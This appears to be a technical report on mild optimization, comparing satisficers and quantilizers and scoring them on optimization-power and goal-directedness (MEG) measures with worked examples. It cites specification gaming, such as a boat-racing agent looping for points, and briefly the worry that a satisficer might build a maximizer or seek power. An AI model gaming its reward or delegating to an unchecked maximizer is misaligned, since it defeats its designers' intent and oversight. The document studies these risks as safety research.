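# How satisficers and quantilizers score on measures of goal-directedness and optimization power

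## Satisficers, quantilizers and the guarantee a mild optimizer can give

Mild optimization is an approach to building decision-making systems, especially AI systems, that settle for a good enough action or pick at random among good ones instead of taking the best action they could find. Designers want such systems because the goal they write down usually leaves out part of what they care about, and the action that scores highest on an incomplete goal often does so because of the omission. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes a program that learned to play the boat-racing game Coastrunners and got its best score by driving in a small circle and hitting the same boost repeatedly instead of completing the race.

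A system that doesn't take the best action may be mild, weak or confused. A weak optimizer would take a better action but cannot find it or carry it out, while a confused one is wrong about its goal or about what its actions do. An observer who sees only that the system didn't take the best action cannot tell these cases apart. The difference matters because a weak optimizer may stop being harmless once it has more computing power. Researchers have proposed measures of how strongly a system pursues a goal, some based on how well utility maximization predicts its choices and others on how improbable its results are. To judge whether these measures can identify a safely mild system, we first need to define exactly what a mild optimizer does and what would make it safe.

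### Good enough

In the standard model of rational choice, utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the chooser. An action's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A maximizer always takes an action with the highest expected utility.

In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, objected that this model demands far too much of any real organism. The chooser has to attach a pay-off to every possible outcome, rank all the pay-offs consistently, and know the probabilities. Simon saw no evidence that people do these calculations in complex situations. He proposed a coarser pay-off with two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, separated by a boundary that psychologists call the aspiration level. His example is a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. This pay-off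 rates offers of $16,000 and $25,000 as equally satisfactory, though any seller would prefer the second. Simon replied that the seller may never face the two offers together, because offers can arrive one at a time and he must accept or refuse each before he hears the next.

Looking for a good enough option can take much less effort than looking for the best one. Simon estimated that a sequence of sixteen chess moves, eight by each player, allows about 10²⁴ legal variations. In each of two middle-game positions, he needed to examine fewer than 100 lines because he looked for a clearly won position rather than the best one. In a second paper the following year, Simon asked how simple a choice mechanism could be and still reproduce the broad features of adaptive behaviour. He used the verb "satisfice" there for what organisms do instead of optimizing.

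In later work on AI, a satisficer is a chooser that accepts any action whose expected utility reaches a set threshold. Simon's version required every possible outcome of the action to be satisfactory, whereas a threshold on expected utility allows a gamble that is good on average but could turn out terribly. Simon's organisms also satisfice because they lack the information and computing capacity to maximize, so in this report's terms they are weak optimizers that cope well. The satisficer that interests AI safety researchers is able to find the best action but settles for any that reaches the threshold.

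An observer may have trouble telling even a satisficer from a maximizer. In his appendix, Simon works out what the house seller should do if he knows the probability of every future offer. The best acceptance price for any day equals what he can expect to get if he does not sell that day. A seller who sets his prices this way maximizes his expected sale price, but his neighbours only see him turn down some offers and then take one that was good enough.

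### Four satisficers

Simon acknowledged that his rule does not guarantee that a satisfactory action exists, or that there is only one. When there are several, the choice among them depends on something other than the rule, so two satisficers with the same goal and threshold can behave very differently.

Simon suggested taking the first satisfactory action found. The market fixes the order of offers for the house seller, but Simon admitted that nobody could predict which of several forced mates a chess player would choose, because there was no theory of the order in which people examine moves. This satisficer's behaviour therefore depends mostly on its search order. If the search starts with the most extreme options, the satisficer will take an extreme one.

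A satisficer might instead take the action that only just clears the threshold. This is a precise target, and finding it can take as much calculation as finding the maximum, even though it sounds like the mildest choice.

A satisficer might also choose at random among the acceptable actions. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2017) analyses an agent of this kind in a setting where some states display a false reward. The agent explores until it has visited every state, picks one uniformly at random from those whose displayed reward is at least δ, goes there and stays. If a false state displays the top reward, a maximizer would go there every time, while the random satisficer is no more likely to pick it than any other state that meets the threshold. Lowering δ makes a false state less likely to be picked, because more true states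 qualify, but it also admits states with lower rewards. The paper's bound on the loss is tightest when δ is one minus the square root of the share of states that are false, which is 0.9 if one state in a hundred is false.

The definition also allows a satisficer to take the best action. When several offers beat his price on the same day, Simon's house seller accepts the highest. A maximizer follows the satisficer's rule whenever the threshold is attainable. So calling a system a satisficer doesn't guarantee that it is mild unless we also specify how it chooses among the acceptable actions.

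### The quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave such a specification in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, a paper for the 2016 AAAI workshop on AI, Ethics, and Society. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), presents quantilization as a way to formalize satisficing.

A quantilizer uses a base distribution, a probability distribution over actions that the designer trusts to be fairly safe. This is usually based on what a human would probably do. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility and takes the top actions that together make up a fraction *q* of the base probability. It then draws one of them at random, in proportion to the base distribution. When *q* = 1, it imitates the base distribution. As *q* shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximizer restricted to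 actions with nonzero base probability.

MIRI's announcement mentions a program whose task is to win money on the stock market and whose goal contains nothing about market crashes. Suppose such a program has ten trading plans, with expected profits of 1 to 10 units, and suppose human traders would choose them with the probabilities in the second row below. (The figures are invented for illustration.)

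| Plan, by expected profit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 18% | 14% | 9% | 5% | 3% | 1% |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10% | 50% | 30% | 10% |

A 0.1-quantilizer samples from the top tenth of the base probability. Plans 10, 9 and 8 supply 1%, 3% and 5%, or 9% in total, and one percentage point of plan 7 completes the tenth. Multiplying these shares by ten gives the third row. The program's expected profit is 8.4 units, against 4.64 for the human traders and 10 for a maximizer.

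If the ten plans had been equally likely under the base distribution, the top tenth would have been plan 10 alone, and the 0.1-quantilizer would have been a maximizer. This means *q* measures mildness only when the base distribution spreads its probability over many actions near the top.

Plans with equal expected utility need a tie-breaking rule. Carey orders tied actions arbitrarily, while *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to the base distribution. The result below holds under either convention.

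### Taylor's bound

Let P(a) be the probability of action *a* under the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The first of Taylor's two theorems relies on the inequality Q(a) ≤ P(a)/*q*, which holds for every action and which Carey restates and proves. The quantilizer therefore makes no action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it is under the base distribution.

An action above the cut-off gets exactly P(a)/q, and an action below it gets zero. The action on the cut-off gets the remaining probability. If T is the total base probability of the actions above the cut-off, they get T/q in total, which leaves 1 − T/q = (q − T)/q. The cut-off action brings the running total to at least q, so its own base probability is at least q − T, and it therefore also gets at most P(a)/q. In the example, the cut-off action is plan 7, which has a base probability of 9% and gets 10%,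 below its limit of 90%.

Now let c(a) be some cost of action *a* that the utility function omits, and suppose that this cost is never negative. Multiply both sides of the inequality by c(a) and add up over all actions:

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ P(a)c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the base distribution's expected cost. A 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most ten times the base distribution's, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most a hundred times. The bound holds even if we don't know what the cost is or which actions incur it.

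Suppose plan 10 makes its money by setting off a crash that does 100 units of damage, and no other plan does any damage. The human traders pick it 1% of the time, so their expected damage is 1. The 0.1-quantilizer picks it 10% of the time, for an expected damage of 10, and a maximizer always picks it, for an expected damage of 100. The quantilizer does exactly as much expected damage as the bound allows, ten times the traders', but nobody would want to run a program that crashes the market 10% of the time. The problem is the base distribution, because traders who crash the market in 1% of their trades are not safe to imitate.

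### Why no other rule does better

Taylor's second theorem shows that the quantilizer has the highest expected utility of any rule whose expected cost, for every non-negative cost function, is at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution.

Quantilization can be derived from the guarantee that a chooser's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times the base distribution's, whichever actions turn out to be harmful. If the chooser makes an action more than 1/*q* times as likely as the base does, and only that action is harmful, the guarantee fails. The guarantee is therefore equivalent to a cap on every action, Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q. The way to maximize expected utility under these caps is quantilization, which gives the best action as much probability as its cap allows, then the second best, and so on until the probability runs out.

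The same argument applies to any chooser, even one not designed as a quantilizer. The largest probability ratio, which is the maximum of Q(a)/P(a) over all actions, is the greatest factor by which the chooser makes any action more likely than the base distribution does. In the worst case, the chooser multiplies the expected cost by exactly this factor. The ratio is at most 1/*q* for a quantilizer. For a chooser that always takes one particular action, it is one divided by the base probability of that action.

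We can use this number to compare the four satisficers with the quantilizers. Each satisficer has a threshold of 7 units, so plans 7 to 10 are acceptable. The satisficer that takes the first acceptable plan searches by drawing plans from the base distribution. The last column shows the worst possible average result, profit minus hidden cost, when the base distribution's expected hidden cost is 1 unit.

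| Chooser | Expected profit | Largest probability ratio | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 4.64 | 1 | 3.64 |
| 0.5-quantilizer | 6.28 | 2 | 4.28 |
| Satisficer, first acceptable | 7.78 | 5.6 | 2.22 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 8.40 | 10 | −1.60 |
| Satisficer, least acceptable | 7.00 | 11.1 | −4.11 |
| Satisficer, random acceptable | 8.50 | 25 | −16.50 |
| Satisficer, best (the maximizer) | 10.00 | 100 | −90.00 |

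The satisficer that takes the first acceptable plan is equivalent to a quantilizer with *q* = 0.18 if it searches by drawing plans from the base distribution, because the acceptable plans, 7 to 10, hold 18% of the base probability. If it searched from the top plan down, it would be the maximizer in the last row. The satisficer that takes the least acceptable plan does worse than the 0.1-quantilizer, with less profit and a larger ratio. The random satisficer is also a quantilizer, but for a base distribution in which all ten plans are equally likely, which is why Everitt and colleagues call their agent "quantilising". The random satisficer takes the rare plan 10 twenty-five times as often as the human traders do.

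### When the assumptions hold

The guarantee assumes that the hidden cost is never negative and that its average under the base distribution is low. Carey relaxed the first assumption and kept a version of the second. In his set-up, the system's true performance is the sum of an explicit reward, which the designer wrote down, and an implicit reward, which the designer did not. Human demonstrations serve as the base distribution, and they are adequate to degree *k* if their average implicit reward is at least −*k*. The idea is that a good teacher may forget to mention something but will at least demonstrate it.

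If the implicit reward can only be a loss, a quantilizer is guaranteed at least its expected explicit reward minus *k*/*q*, and no other strategy has a better guarantee. The best *q* depends on *k* and the explicit rewards. In the trading example with *k* = 1, the best *q* is 0.5, as the table suggests. With *k* = 0.1, the 0.1-quantilizer is guaranteed 7.4 units, compared with 4.54 for imitation. Quantilization is worthwhile when the hidden loss in the demonstrations is small and some fairly common actions are much better than average.

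Allowing for hidden benefits weakens the guarantee. If each plan might also bring an unrecorded gain of up to 1 unit, gains on the other nine can offset a larger loss on plan 10, leaving the human average at −1. The 0.1-quantilizer's worst case then falls from −1.6 to −10.6. If the hidden gains have no ceiling and the losses no floor, every strategy except exact imitation loses its guarantee. MIRI's announcement acknowledges a practical form of this problem when it lists cases where quantilizers do badly, including those where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Good and bad results may cancel out on average for a human, but a quantilizer reweights the actions and can lose the good results while keeping the bad ones.

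Carey also considered the reverse case, in which hidden losses are limited but hidden gains are not. Either plain maximizing or plain imitation then gives the best guarantee. If no trading plan could hide a loss of more than 3 units, the maximizer would be guaranteed at least 7 units and the 0.1-quantilizer only 5.4. The case for mildness therefore depends on actions being able to turn out far worse than their score but not much better, which seems a fair description of the danger from a program that might crash a market.

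The second assumption, a base distribution of low expected cost, is harder to satisfy. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an online essay on building a quantilizer, says that nobody knows how to write such a distribution down. It proposes training a generative model on human text and asking it how a good person would do the task. Drawing several answers and returning the best then approximates a quantilizer. The essay warns that the model might produce the plan of somebody who only believes themselves to be good, and that the more answers one draws, the further the best one will be from anything a normal person would do. A reader comments that the guarantee fails unless the hidden cost of each action has an upper bound. That condition is too strict, since individual costs can be arbitrarily large as long as their average under the base distribution is small. But the author replies by doubting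 that anyone has a useful bound on the cost, and the same doubt applies to the average, because an action too rare to appear in any record of human behaviour can still dominate it.

### What will count as safely mild

Here, a chooser counts as safely mild if its largest probability ratio relative to a trustworthy base distribution is low. How low it must be depends on how often the base distribution leads to disaster. If humans doing a task cause a disaster once in a billion tries, a chooser with a ratio of 100 would cause one at most once in ten million tries, which may be tolerable. If humans cause one once in a thousand tries, the same ratio allows a disaster as often as once in ten tries, which may well not be tolerable.

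This is one of several possible criteria, and it is cautious because it guards against every non-negative cost, including costs that do not exist. A program that always switches itself off has a very large ratio if humans seldom do that, even though it may be the safest program there is. In the trading example, the least-acceptable satisficer never chooses plan 10, so with the crash as described it does no damage and earns its full 7 units. Its worst case is poor because the hidden cost could be on plan 7 instead. The criterion is meant for designers who do not know which plans are dangerous, and someone who does know can do better than it.

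A low ratio also gives little protection if the base distribution is itself dangerous. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* applies its analysis to quantilizers whose base distribution is uniform over the available options. If most of those options involve gaining power or resources, a draw from the top tenth probably does too, and the bound still holds but doesn't make that outcome unlikely.

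The criterion doesn't measure competence either. A system that imitates the base distribution has a ratio of 1, the lowest possible, even if it does so because it cannot rank its options. A quantilizer with a mistaken utility function still stays within 1/*q*, because the proof doesn't assume that the ranking is right. So a weak or confused system can satisfy the same bound as a capable mild one. They differ in the expected utility they get for a given ratio, and perhaps in what happens when someone improves them.

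Moreover, the bound covers only a single choice. MIRI's announcement reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. It also raises the old worry that a satisficer might build a maximizer to do its work, but says a quantilizer will avoid this as long as such delegation is very unlikely under its base distribution. LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a design anyone could build today.

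## How the two kinds of measure work

Outcome-based and behavioral measures both compare a chooser with chance. On an outcome-based measure, a chooser scores high if chance would seldom have produced a result as good. On a behavioral measure, it scores high if an observer can predict its actions much better by assuming it has a goal than by assuming it acts at random. Nobody designed either kind for mild optimizers, so we have to work out from the definitions how a satisficer or a quantilizer would score.

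### Improbable results

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, proposed optimization power as a measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It requires a preference order, which ranks outcomes from best to worst, and a way of measuring the space of possible outcomes. If the space is finite, we can simply count. Take the number of outcomes at least as good as the one the chooser reached and divide it by the number of all outcomes. This fraction is the size of the target that the chooser hit, and its optimization power is the negative base-two logarithm of the fraction:

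OP = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes).

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a LessWrong post that reviews several such measures, gives the example of a chooser that reaches the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight outcomes are at least that good, so the fraction is 1/4 and the optimization power is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits and the worst 0. Each halving of the fraction adds one bit, so a one-in-a-million result scores about 20 bits and a one-in-a-trillion result about 40.

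Counting treats all outcomes as equally likely, which can give odd results. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines two buttons side by side, one of which brings about the best possible world while the other delivers a taco. If we count over all possible worlds, pressing the first button shows vastly more optimization power than pressing the second, although the two are equally easy to press. The post's own definition replaces the count with a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the chooser does nothing or takes some default action. Yudkowsky's version had already allowed for unequal weights of this kind. The formula becomes

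OP = −log₂ (default probability of an outcome at least as good).

Now 2 bits means the default would do this well one time in four. If the default is to press one of the two buttons at random, the best world has a probability of one half under the default, so it scores 1 bit. The same reader warns that choosing the default distribution is then most of the problem.

Yudkowsky interprets the score as how surprised an observer would be by a result this good if there were no optimizer, so he treats a high score as strong evidence of one. One of his readers objected that this repeats the fallacy behind p-values, because it leaves out how probable the result would be if there *were* an optimizer. If we knew that any optimizer would manage at least 100 bits, a result of 10 bits would be evidence against one, even though chance does that well only once in 1,024 tries. The objection is especially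 serious for mild optimizers, which deliberately optimize less than they could. A middling score could come from a mild optimizer, a weak one or a lucky random chooser, and to tell which is most likely, we would need to know how often each gets such a score.

The score doesn't depend on effort either. Another reader complained that the formula leaves out the number of trials. A third asked whether climbing a single hill should count for less than finding the highest of many peaks, and Yudkowsky answered that he was measuring only the size of the target, not how hard it is for a particular kind of search to reach. So a chooser that drew an outcome by luck on its first try gets the same score as one that compared a million outcomes to find the same one.

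### What a random chooser gets

A policy is a rule that gives each action a probability. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* scores a randomized policy by averaging optimization power over the outcomes the policy might produce. A policy that is equally likely to reach the best or the worst of eight outcomes, and never reaches the others, therefore averages 1.5 bits.

A chooser that draws from the default distribution averages more than zero, because no outcome scores below zero and most score above it. With eight equally likely outcomes, the scores from best to worst are 3, 2, 1.42, 1, 0.68, 0.42, 0.19 and 0 bits, and their average is 1.09. With a hundred outcomes, the average is 1.40.

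The limit is about 1.44 bits, as a short calculation shows. To score at least *b* bits, a random draw has to land in the top 2⁻ᵇ of the default probability. If the outcomes are finely graded, the chance of that is exactly 2⁻ᵇ. The average of a quantity that is never negative equals the sum, over all levels, of its chance of reaching each level, which here is

∫₀^∞ 2⁻ᵇ db = 1/ln 2 ≈ 1.44.

Ties and coarse grading only lower the average. If all outcomes are equally good, everyone scores zero.

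Alex Altair similarly notes in a footnote to *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) that a randomly chosen state has an even chance of ranking above the median, so the "default" amount of optimization is in some sense one bit. Altair would have preferred the average state to score zero and the worst to score less, but expects that in practice people will care about the difference between two states' scores, which doesn't depend on where zero is set. We can likewise subtract the random chooser's average from a policy's average. A policy that averages 1.4 bits on a finely graded problem has done no better than the random chooser.

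### Trying to count utilities

A preference order ranks outcomes but doesn't show how much better one is than another. Suppose three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 99 and 100. A chooser that gets the middle one scores log₂(3/2), or 0.58 bits. It would score the same if the utilities were 0, 1 and 100, even though it would then get only 1% of the maximum utility. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* treats this as a defect. It matters a good deal for satisficers, because a satisficer with a threshold of 90 would accept the middle outcome in the first case and refuse it in the second.

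Altair sees no defect. On this view, a chooser needs utilities only to decide between gambles, and many things optimize without doing that, such as space probes that roll to the bottom of a crater. Yudkowsky does suggest bringing utilities in by ranking *plans* by expected utility and scoring a plan by how improbably good it is among all possible plans. This fits quantilizers well, since they also rank their actions by expected utility. But the utilities affect the score only through the ranking.

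*Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers three candidates for a more sensitive measure. Finding one is difficult because a utility function has no natural zero or unit. If we add a constant to every utility, or multiply them all by a positive number, the new function describes the same preferences, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. A good measure shouldn't change when we do this.

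The simplest candidate replaces the share of default probability with the share of default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one being scored. If the eight outcomes have utilities of 1 to 8, the top two account for 15 of the 36 units, so the second best outcome scores 1.26 bits. Adding 100 to every utility leaves preferences unchanged, but the top two then account for 215 of 836 units and the score rises to 1.96 bits.

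We can fix this by measuring every utility from the worst outcome on the list. The top two outcomes then supply 13 of the 28 units of utility, for a score of 1.11 bits wherever we put the zero. However, the score now depends on which other outcomes are on the list, including impossible ones. If we add an impossible outcome with a utility of −1,000, the score rises from 1.11 to 2.00 bits. All eight real outcomes are now about equally far above the worst one, so the score hardly reflects the differences in utility it was meant to include, and it approaches ordinary optimization power. According to the post, adding an outcome with zero probability and a hugely negative utility can instead make the score arbitrarily low, because nearly all the credit goes to avoiding a disaster that was never possible. The post's formula does not support this claim.

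The third candidate comes from John Wentworth, who showed how to turn a utility function into a probability distribution in which each extra unit of utility doubles an outcome's probability (in base two). Maximizing expected utility is then equivalent to minimizing the average number of bits used to describe the outcome. But the number of bits by which one action beats another is the difference in their expected utilities, so multiplying all the utilities by ten multiplies the bits by ten. The post ends without a measure that passes all its tests.

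### The mouse and the cheese

Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, uses utilities but avoids the problem of scale. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) bases it on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. The paper's example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid, with cheese to the left or the right with equal probability. The mouse observes which side the cheese is on, then moves left or right. Suppose it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. How goal-directed is it?

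We begin by proposing a utility function, say +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Next we predict how a mouse with this utility function would behave. The prediction has to allow for mistakes, because if we assumed that the mouse always takes the best action, a single wrong move would have a predicted probability of zero and would refute the hypothesis. To cover every level of competence, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that attains each expected utility the mouse could attain. They measure randomness by entropy, which is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability a policy gives to its own actions. They use the most random policy so that they assume nothing about the mouse beyond how well it does.

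In a single choice these are the Boltzmann policies, which give action *a* the probability

π_β(a) = exp(β·U(a)) ÷ Σ exp(β·U(b)),

where U(a) is the expected utility of *a* and the sum runs over all actions *b*. The parameter β sets how sharply the policy favours better actions. At β = 0 the policy is uniformly random, as β grows it approaches a maximizer, and with β below zero it favours the worse actions.

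The third step is to find the β that best predicts the mouse's behaviour. The standard score for a prediction is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If a Boltzmann policy moves towards the cheese with probability *p*, its score is 0.8 ln *p* + 0.2 ln(1 − *p*), which is highest at *p* = 0.8. This corresponds to β = ln 2, or about 0.69, and gives a score of −0.50. Finally, we subtract the score of a coin toss, which is ln ½, or −0.69. The mouse's MEG is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19 nats. A nat is the natural-logarithm version of a bit and equals 1.44 bits.

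A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable with a very large β. Its prediction score is 0 and its MEG is 0.69, the maximum with two actions. MEG is far from linear in how often the mouse gets the cheese. It is 0.02 for a mouse that succeeds 60% of the time, 0.37 at 90%, and 0.64 at 99%.

MacDermott and colleagues also mention earlier work by Laurent Orseau and others, who modelled an imperfect agent as a noisy maximizer, which acts at random a fixed share of the time and otherwise takes the best action. A noisy maximizer is equally likely to take any inferior action, whereas a Boltzmann policy is more likely to make a small mistake than a large one.

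### Properties of the score

MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG is never negative and never exceeds log *N* for a choice among *N* actions. A uniformly random policy scores zero, and a policy that always takes the single best action scores log *N*. The limits add up over a series of choices, so larger problems allow higher scores, and scores from problems of different sizes are not directly comparable. If several actions tie for best, the maximum is lower, because a Boltzmann policy must split its prediction evenly among them.

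MEG doesn't change when we add a constant to the utility function or change its unit. If we double every utility, the best-fitting β halves and the predictions stay the same. If we didn't refit β, MEG would have the same problem that made Wentworth's approach fail. For a mouse that always gets the cheese, a Boltzmann policy with β fixed at 1 has a prediction score of −0.13 under the original utilities and −0.018 under the doubled ones, even though the mouse behaves the same way in both cases.

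Because β can be negative, multiplying the utilities by −1 doesn't change the score either. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, and a policy that reliably *minimizes* a utility function can score as high as one that maximizes it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely a result is to be an accident, and that consistently missing the cheese is not accidental. They also suggest making the score negative for any policy that does worse than random. This simple adjustment seems well worth making in safety work, because it distinguishes systems that ruin a goal from systems that serve it.

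A system also scores zero for any utility function it cannot affect. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) bases a critique on such cases. If the grid contains no cheese, every strategy is optimal, and a mouse that searches for cheese gets the same score as one that wanders about. The same happens if a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the zero doesn't show an absence of goals in these cases, because it is also the maximum possible score. MacDermott and colleagues would probably agree, since they describe MEG as a measure of the evidence for goal-directedness and warn that a lack of evidence doesn't imply a lack of goals. A zero may mean that the system acts at random, or that nothing it could do would have changed the utility.

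### Only expected utility counts

When the utility function is known, the only thing about the chooser that affects MEG is its expected utility. MacDermott and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but it follows quickly from a formula they use to compute MEG.

Let G(β) be the predictive gain, which is how much better the Boltzmann policy with parameter β predicts the chooser than a uniform guess does. MEG is the highest value of G. The formula gives the slope of G as

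dG/dβ = (chooser's expected utility) − (Boltzmann policy's expected utility).

At β = 0 the Boltzmann policy is a uniform guess, so G(0) = 0 for every chooser, and the slope determines the rest of the curve. The second term in the slope depends only on β and the available options, so the chooser affects the curve only through the first term, which is the chooser's expected utility. Two choosers with the same expected utility on the same problem therefore have the same curve and the same MEG.

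We can check this directly for a single choice. The logarithm of π_β(a) is β·U(a) minus a quantity that is the same for all actions. The average of this logarithm over the chooser's actions therefore depends on the chooser only through its expected utility, which is its average of U(a).

The slope is zero at the peak, so the Boltzmann policy there has the same expected utility as the chooser. It is the most random policy that does as well as the chooser, and MEG equals log *N* minus its entropy. This is also the policy's KL divergence from uniformly random choice, where KL divergence is the average logarithm of the probability ratio between two distributions, taken under the first. In a single choice, known-utility MEG is therefore the smallest KL divergence from uniformly random choice at which any policy can reach the chooser's expected utility.

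So a quantilizer, a satisficer and a noisy maximizer that do equally well get the same score, whatever actions they take. In the trading example, the 0.1-quantilizer and the satisficer that picks at random among acceptable plans have almost the same expected profit, so their scores must be close, even though the satisficer's largest probability ratio is two and a half times the quantilizer's.

### When any utility function will do

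Often an observer doesn't know what a system might be pursuing. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that may be trying to change its users' preferences in an unknown direction. Unknown-utility MEG is the highest MEG over a class of utility functions. For the mouse, if utility depends only on whether it gets the cheese, there are three functions to try, since scale doesn't matter: cheese is better, cheese is worse, or the mouse is indifferent. The highest MEG is again 0.19. For richer classes, such as all the functions a given neural network can represent, a computer has to search for the best function and may miss it, so the result is only a lower bound.

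The wider the class, the less the score depends on what the chooser wants. Consider a single choice among *N* actions, each of which leads to its own distinct outcome, and allow any utility function over the outcomes. Let π(a) be the probability that the chooser takes action *a*. Now set the utility of each outcome to log π(a) and take β = 1. The Boltzmann policy for this utility function is exactly π, and no prediction of a random chooser can score better on average than its true probabilities. If the chooser never takes some action, we give that action a very low utility and get as close to π as we like. The prediction score is then the average of log π(a), which is minus the chooser's entropy, and subtracting the score of a uniform guess gives

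unknown-utility MEG = log *N* − (entropy of the chooser's policy).

This is the KL divergence of the policy from uniformly random choice. It measures how concentrated the chooser's behaviour is, so a loaded die would get the same score as an agent with the same probabilities. MacDermott and colleagues note that if the class of utility functions is rich enough, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions. They therefore advise against measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs. The formula extends their point to random policies. Neither this result nor the one about expected utility seems to have been published, judging by a single search of preprints, but both take only a few lines to derive and others may well have noticed them.

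The scores differ even on a problem with three options, worth 0, 1 and 2 units and equally likely by default. All scores here are in bits.

| Chooser | Expected utility | Known-utility MEG | Unknown-utility MEG | Optimization power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Best or worst, half the time each | 1 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Always the middle option | 1 | 0 | 1.58 | 0.58 |
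| Always the best option | 2 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |

The chooser that always takes the middle option is perfectly predictable, but its known-utility MEG is zero because it does no better than chance. Its unknown-utility MEG is as high as the maximizer's, because some utility function ranks the middle option first. Its average optimization power is below the random chooser's.

Unknown-utility MEG is closely related to the largest probability ratio, the criterion for safe mildness. In a single choice with distinct outcomes, unknown-utility MEG is the average logarithm of the chooser's probability ratios, with uniformly random choice in place of the trusted base distribution. This average can be low even when the largest ratio is high, if the chooser only occasionally takes an action that is even rarer under the base distribution. Uniformly random choice may also be very different from what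 a careful human would do.

Optimization power faces the same difficulty when the preferences are unknown. Yudkowsky gives the example of thirty coin flips that produce a random-looking string. If a mind wanted exactly that string, the result is worth 30 bits, so we need a reason to think there was no such mind. He answers that a supposed preference must shorten our description of what we observe by more than the length of the description of the preference itself. MacDermott and colleagues mention a penalty on complicated utility functions as an alternative, but they instead exclude the system's actions from the variables that the utility function may depend on. A mouse that always runs left gets the cheese half the time, so it scores zero for every utility function about cheese, though it would score the full 0.69 nats for a utility function about direction.

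An observer can also watch the system in many different situations, which makes it harder for an invented utility function to fit. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites a result by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh that an observer who is free to design the environments can in principle identify an agent's goal. The result needs strong assumptions, which the paper considers unlikely to hold for language model agents. One is that the agent maximizes its utility, which a mild optimizer is designed not to do.

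## Eight ways of choosing, scored on one problem

Suppose a chooser has 1,024 possible actions, each with a different outcome. We rank the actions from best to worst, and utility falls by one unit with each step down the ranking. The base distribution is uniform, so each action has a probability of 1/1,024. We also use it as the default distribution for optimization power, so that we compare the chooser with uniform random choice on every measure. Since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, the highest possible score on each measure is 10 bits. We invented this problem and calculated the figures in this section from the definitions.

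The maximizer takes the best action and the minimizer takes the worst. The quantilizer, with *q* = 1/16, draws at random from the best 64 actions. The satisficer takes the action that only just clears its threshold, which is the utility of the 64th best action. Best-of-16 is a weak optimizer because it searches only sixteen actions, drawn at random from the base distribution, and takes the best of them.

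Two noisy maximizers take the best action, except that one draws at random from all 1,024 actions 6.2% of the time and the other does so 54% of the time. We chose each rate so that the noisy maximizer would match the quantilizer on one score. The last chooser maximizes an unrelated goal and represents a confused optimizer. The first three scores in the table are in bits.

| Chooser | Optimization power | Known-utility MEG | Unknown-utility MEG | Largest probability ratio |
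|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,024 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 1/16 | 5.38 | 3.56 | 4 | 16 |
| Satisficer, takes the 64th best | 4 | 2.57 | 10 | 1,024 |
| Best-of-16 | 4.82 | 2.64 | 2.65 | 15.9 |
| Noisy maximizer, random 6.2% of the time | 9.47 | 3.56 | 9.05 | 961 |
| Noisy maximizer, random 54% of the time | 5.38 | 0.49 | 3.61 | 471.5 |
| Minimizer | 0 | 10 | 10 | 1,024 |
| Maximizer of an unrelated goal | depends on where it lands | depends on where it lands | 10 | 1,024 |

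For comparison, a uniformly random chooser averages 1.44 bits of optimization power, scores zero on both versions of MEG, and has a ratio of 1.

### Working out a row

The quantilizer's row shows how to calculate the scores. When the quantilizer draws the best action, only one action in 1,024 is at least as good, so it scores 10 bits of optimization power. When it draws the 64th best, one action in 16 is at least as good, so it scores 4 bits. The average over the 64 actions it can draw is 5.38 bits.

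Known-utility MEG depends only on the chooser's expected utility, which here means its average rank of 32.5. The score is 10 bits minus the entropy of the most random policy with the same average rank. That is a Boltzmann policy that takes the best action 3.1% of the time and makes each further action 3.1% less likely than the one before it. Its entropy is 6.44 bits, so MEG is 3.56 bits.

The quantilizer's other two scores are easier to calculate. It chooses uniformly among 64 actions, so its entropy is 6 bits and its unknown-utility MEG is 10 − 6 = 4. It takes each of those actions with probability 1/64 instead of 1/1,024, a ratio of 16.

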